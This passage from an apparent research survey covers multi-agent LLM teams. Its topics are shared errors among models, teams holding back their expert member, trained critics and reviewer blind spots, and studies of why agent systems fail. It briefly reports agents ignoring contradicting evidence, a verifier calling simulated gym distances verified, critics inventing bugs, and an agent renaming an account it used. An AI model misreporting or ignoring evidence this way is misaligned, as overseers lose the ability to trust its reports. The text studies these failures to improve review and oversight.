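| Question | Wrong in the north team | Wrong in the south team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both teams, every model misses two questions and every pair misses exactly one question together, so all the correlations are zero. But a majority vote gets three questions right in the north team and only one in the south team. Discussion could help the south team more, because some model always has the right answer and the others only need to recognise it. In the north team, no model has the right answer to question 1, so none can correct the others.

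Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17 (5.2%). The best single model scored 83.6%, and a system that picked the right answer whenever any model had it would have scored 94.8%. Debate could score higher than that, because Du and colleagues observed that debaters sometimes reach an answer none of them had at first.

Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures, because some model in a large group will probably guess right. For each of 79 science questions with answer options, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. Most experiments on conformity use multiple-choice questions, so they may understate how often no agent in a team has the right answer.

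### Whether mixing model families helps

Building a team from different developers' models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. On MMLU-Pro, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.402 between models from the same family and 0.380 between models from different families. On a mixture of easier tests, the correlations were 0.528 and 0.459. Yang and colleagues also found that juries of different models did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

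Mixing models can also bring in weaker members. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models. On average, a trio's majority vote was ten points less accurate than its best member on MMLU-Pro and two points less accurate on the easier tests. Two weak models can outvote a strong one even when the three rarely make the same mistake.

Mixing models worked better when they were about equally accurate. In one comparison, three answers from different models beat three from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. On competition mathematics, the gain was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. Before combining models, a developer should check that they are similarly accurate and fail on different questions.

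Discussion could in principle let the strong member persuade the weak ones. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, the team with one model of each kind improved on MMLU from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Qian's mixed groups voiced more disagreement than groups of copies of one model, but changed their chosen options about as rarely as the other groups. In two-member debates, 43.7% of the mixed groups' hostile replies leaned towards disagreement, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model.

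### Teams that hold back their best member

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied whether teams use what their best member knows. In one exercise, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent had received NASA's reasoning about each item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking error was 79% larger than the expert's own. When Pappu and colleagues told the team who the expert was, the error was still 82% larger than the expert's, so the difficulty was not in identifying the expert. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

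In one discussion, agents wanted to move a heating unit up the list. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and that spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams had larger errors when they compromised more often (a correlation of 0.55 with the gap between team and expert) and smaller errors when they deferred more often (−0.44). These correlations don't establish cause, and the agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both now old.

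Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
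| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

They report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. "Best member" here means whichever model was right on each question, so the comparison is with the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the shortfall is (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41%. The team was one point behind the best single model on that test, which is well within the margin of error for 100 questions. It clearly trailed the best single model only on mathematics.

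Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But Pappu and colleagues chose the expert for each question by checking which models had answered correctly, and a developer wouldn't have that information in practice.

On the ranking exercises, the gap between team and expert widened as teams grew from two agents to eight. The same tendency to compromise also offered some protection against sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the final ranking got only slightly worse. A team trained to defer to experts might lose that protection if a saboteur could pass as an expert.

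## Reviewers and critics in agent systems

The teams in the previous section mostly discussed a question until they had an answer. Agents that work for hours also produce plans, code and intermediate results that later steps rely on, so a mistake can spread long before the final output. Many systems therefore have one agent review another's work before later steps use it.

### Who reviews what

In the simplest arrangement, a proposer writes a code change, and a reviewer reads the request and the change. If the reviewer objects, the proposer revises, and they repeat this until the reviewer approves or they reach a limit on rounds. The reviewer makes the decision if it can block a change, but if it can only advise, the proposer decides and may ignore the advice. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that consulted a stronger model on software tasks. When the system dictated the consultations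 instead of leaving them to the agent, it became common in failed runs for the agent to ignore the advice.

Several agents can also write rival proposals for another agent to compare side by side and rank, and the system uses the top one. If there are three proposals and each independently has a 30% chance of being bad, all three are bad only 2.7% of the time, so there is nearly always a good one. But the top proposal may still be bad, so the ranker also needs the option of rejecting them all.

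A coordinator divides a task among workers and checks their results before combining them. It can send a result back or leave it out of the final output. However, workers have to compress their findings into messages, so the coordinator may not see the evidence behind a claim. In a pipeline with no coordinator, each agent may assume that an earlier one has done the checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

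Besides reading the work, some reviewers can take actions such as running the proposed code, opening a file or looking up a source. The system can then require a change to pass certain tests, regardless of the reviewer's verdict.

### Finding flaws and inventing them

Early work on model critics aimed to help human reviewers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In an example of the task, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

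The model had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect, so some of its objections were bound to be wrong or trivial. Saunders and colleagues also trained it to estimate whether an answer had any flaws and whether a critique was valid. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their ability to write them did not clearly catch up with their ability to tell good answers from flawed ones. A model might therefore detect a flaw without being able to explain it to a reviewer.

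In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into this code, so they knew what a good review should find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other programmers from the same pool, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

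However, CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To adjust this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. Increasing the bonus led to critiques that included more of the real bugs but also more invented ones. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught a similar number of bugs to the model alone, with fewer invented ones.

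CriticGPT also reviewed training data that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second raters gave a similarly low rating to 6% of these answers. The gap partly reflects CriticGPT's choice of answers, since the 24% covers only those it had flagged.

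### Self-correction and outside feedback

The proposer can also check its own work, which takes less compute. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Later models can improve slightly by rechecking their answers, as GPT-4o did when Hao and colleagues had it reconsider disputed questions on its own.

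*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) lists people, tools and other models as sources of outside feedback. Some of these are more independent of the proposer than others. A second model with the same training may repeat the proposer's mistake, but a failed test doesn't depend on either model's judgment.

### What trained critics achieve now

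*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained critics on mathematics problems with known answers. A fixed proposer answered a problem, the critic judged the answer and gave feedback, and the proposer revised. Rewarding critics whenever the revised answer was right made them too cautious. They rarely spoiled a right answer, but they also corrected few wrong ones. Xi and colleagues then gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for preserving a right one. This made critics too aggressive, and they put more right answers at risk.

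The solution was to train the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded it only for judging correctly whether an answer was right, and the second also rewarded it when the revised answer was right. On competition mathematics with a three-billion-parameter model, this critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with at most 69.3% for critics trained in other ways. The gain in revised answers was much smaller: 48.6% were right, compared with at most 46.1% with the other critics. The proposer probably couldn't fix many of the errors that the critic had learned to detect.

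A critic can be useful even if it is weaker than the proposer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which then revised them. The larger model's success rate rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following precise instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. With a different pair of models, accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

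Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. When they reused critiques that had misled the proposer into abandoning a right answer, at least one of 16 revised answers was right on 88.0% of the instruction tasks, compared with 77.8% for 16 answers without revision. On the science questions, revision with misleading critiques gave no benefit (83.3% compared with 83.8%).

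### What a reviewer with blind spots misses

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and 30 are bad. A reviewer catches 80% of the bad proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. It lets through 6 bad proposals and 63 good ones, so the error rate falls from 30% to 6/69, or about 9%, at the cost of 7 good proposals. More generally, if a share b of proposals is bad, and the reviewer rejects a share c of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, the error rate among accepted proposals is

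b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Review becomes less worthwhile as the proposer improves. If only 5 of the 100 proposals are bad, the same reviewer catches 4 of them but rejects 9 or 10 good ones. About 70% of its rejections are mistakes, compared with 23% before.

This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer is equally good at catching every kind of bad proposal. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a reviewer may miss what the proposer missed. Suppose 15 of the 30 bad proposals rely on the outdated library documentation, and the reviewer relies on it too. The reviewer catches none of these and 80% of the other 15. The table also shows the results when a second reviewer of the same kind has to approve each proposal.

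| Review | Bad proposals accepted | Good proposals accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| One reviewer, no shared blind spot | 6 | 63 | 9% |
| Two reviewers, no shared blind spot | 1.2 | 56.7 | 2% |
| One reviewer, shared blind spot | 18 | 63 | 22% |
| Two reviewers, shared blind spot | 15.6 | 56.7 | 22% |

When the blind spot is shared, the second reviewer rejects about six more good proposals and barely changes the error rate. A developer might not discover this by testing the reviewer. McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models naturally make, so a reviewer that catches 80% of inserted bugs could still miss most of the proposer's own mistakes.

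### How errors spread between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had experts read the records of runs by popular multi-agent systems. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking. At first, the experts' labels agreed little beyond what chance would produce (Cohen's kappa of 0.24), but kappa rose to 0.88 after they revised the definitions.

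Many of the systems had a reviewer, but its checks were often superficial. Confirming that code compiles, for example, doesn't establish that it does what the user asked. ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company, got only a third of its programming tasks right. Adding a check against the task's overall aim raised its success rate by 15.6%, which Cemri and colleagues considered too little to make the system reliable.

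Their list of failures comes from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found other types of failure among agents that keep their information private. For example, one agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of arranging agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task, and gave each arrangement the same total budget for reasoning.

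| Arrangement | Who checks the work | Tasks completed | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | No other agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent workers | Nobody | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Peers who debate | The other workers | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Coordinator and workers | The coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator, with messages between workers | Both | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. They are not ratios of failed tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of task error rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the averages in the table, that ratio is 63.0/53.4, or 1.18, for independent workers and roughly 1 for the other teams.

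The arrangements that included checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, but completed about the same share of tasks. Since the budget was fixed, agents that used more of it on messages had less left for the work.

The averages also combine very different results from different tasks. In financial analysis, workers could study news, company filings and operations separately, and a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning task in the game Minecraft, a coordinator lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials and craft it. The coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

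Extra agents generally didn't help when a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the tasks. This is consistent with how review works, since a better proposer leaves a reviewer fewer errors to catch and more good work to wrongly reject.

The study doesn't establish that coordinators help by stopping errors from spreading. The amplification figure did not predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.658). Independent workers were also a weak comparison, because the system just joined their outputs. Choosing among those outputs with a majority vote or a ranker might have done considerably better.

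### Evidence that agents ignore

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems to trace errors from their source to the final failure. In the runs where they could measure when the error entered, it typically did so 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the most common sources were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

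In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The sample probably makes repair look rarer than it is, because it includes only failed runs, and a run in which agents found and fixed the error might have succeeded. Wang and colleagues did find errors that agents had repaired before a different error caused the failure.

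They also judged which controls could have both observed the error and reached the affected part of the system. More than one control could qualify in each run.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the worker didn't use | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
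| A recorded source for each stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

A language model made these judgments from the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The percentages are therefore more useful for choosing which controls to try than for predicting how many failures they would prevent. Wang and colleagues also did not have people check how consistently the model applied their categories.

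The information a verifier needs may depend on where an error came from. In 44 runs, a verifier approved something wrong. The original error was a bad decision in 16 of these runs, a made-up claim in another 16, and a garbled handoff between agents in six. To catch a made-up claim, the verifier would have needed the claim's source. To catch a garbled handoff, it would have needed the user's original request, because without it the verifier might have approved a correct solution to the wrong task.

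Some errors also need to be caught before the agent acts. In a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer could have ended the wait, but restoring the agent's earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

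Some failures had causes other than an agent's work. In one set of 58 runs, a content filter cut off the coordinator in 26. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the set blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures.

### Reading the code or running it

A critic that only reads code has to predict what the code will do. If it trusts the same outdated documentation as the proposer, it will make the same wrong prediction. Running the code in the production environment shows how the library behaves. Suppose that in the example of 100 proposals, running the code exposes 12 of the 15 mistakes the proposer and reviewer share. Then the number of bad proposals that get through falls from 18 to 6, and the error rate returns to about 9%.

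Tools can also limit how often critics invent flaws. A critic that claims a program fails can be required to supply an input that makes it fail, as in *RLAC*, where an outside checker tested each alleged fault. To check a factual claim, the critic can open the cited source. Wang and colleagues judged that recording a source for every stored fact would have been the most direct control in 20 of the 95 failures, more than any other control, mainly because it would have blocked fabrications.

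But a test checks only what its writer thought to check. If the critic misreads the request the same way the proposer did, it may write a test that the wrong program passes. Someone still has to read the request and decide what the program should do. This may partly explain why tests could have caught far fewer of the failures than a judge reading the unused evidence, though many of the tasks involved answering questions rather than writing code.

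Access to tools does not guarantee a better review. The programmers in McAleese and colleagues' experiment could run code and consult manuals, but they caught fewer inserted bugs than CriticGPT, which wrote its critiques from the question and answer alone. The programmers made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved. None of these studies gave the same critic the same proposals with and without tools, so they do not show how much the tools help.

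A reviewer also needs to see exactly how an agent used a tool. In some of the runs Wang and colleagues studied, an agent supplied a placeholder, such as a dummy access key for a map service, and the tool returned a success message. A reviewer who saw only that message, and not the placeholder, would have had no reason to reject the result.
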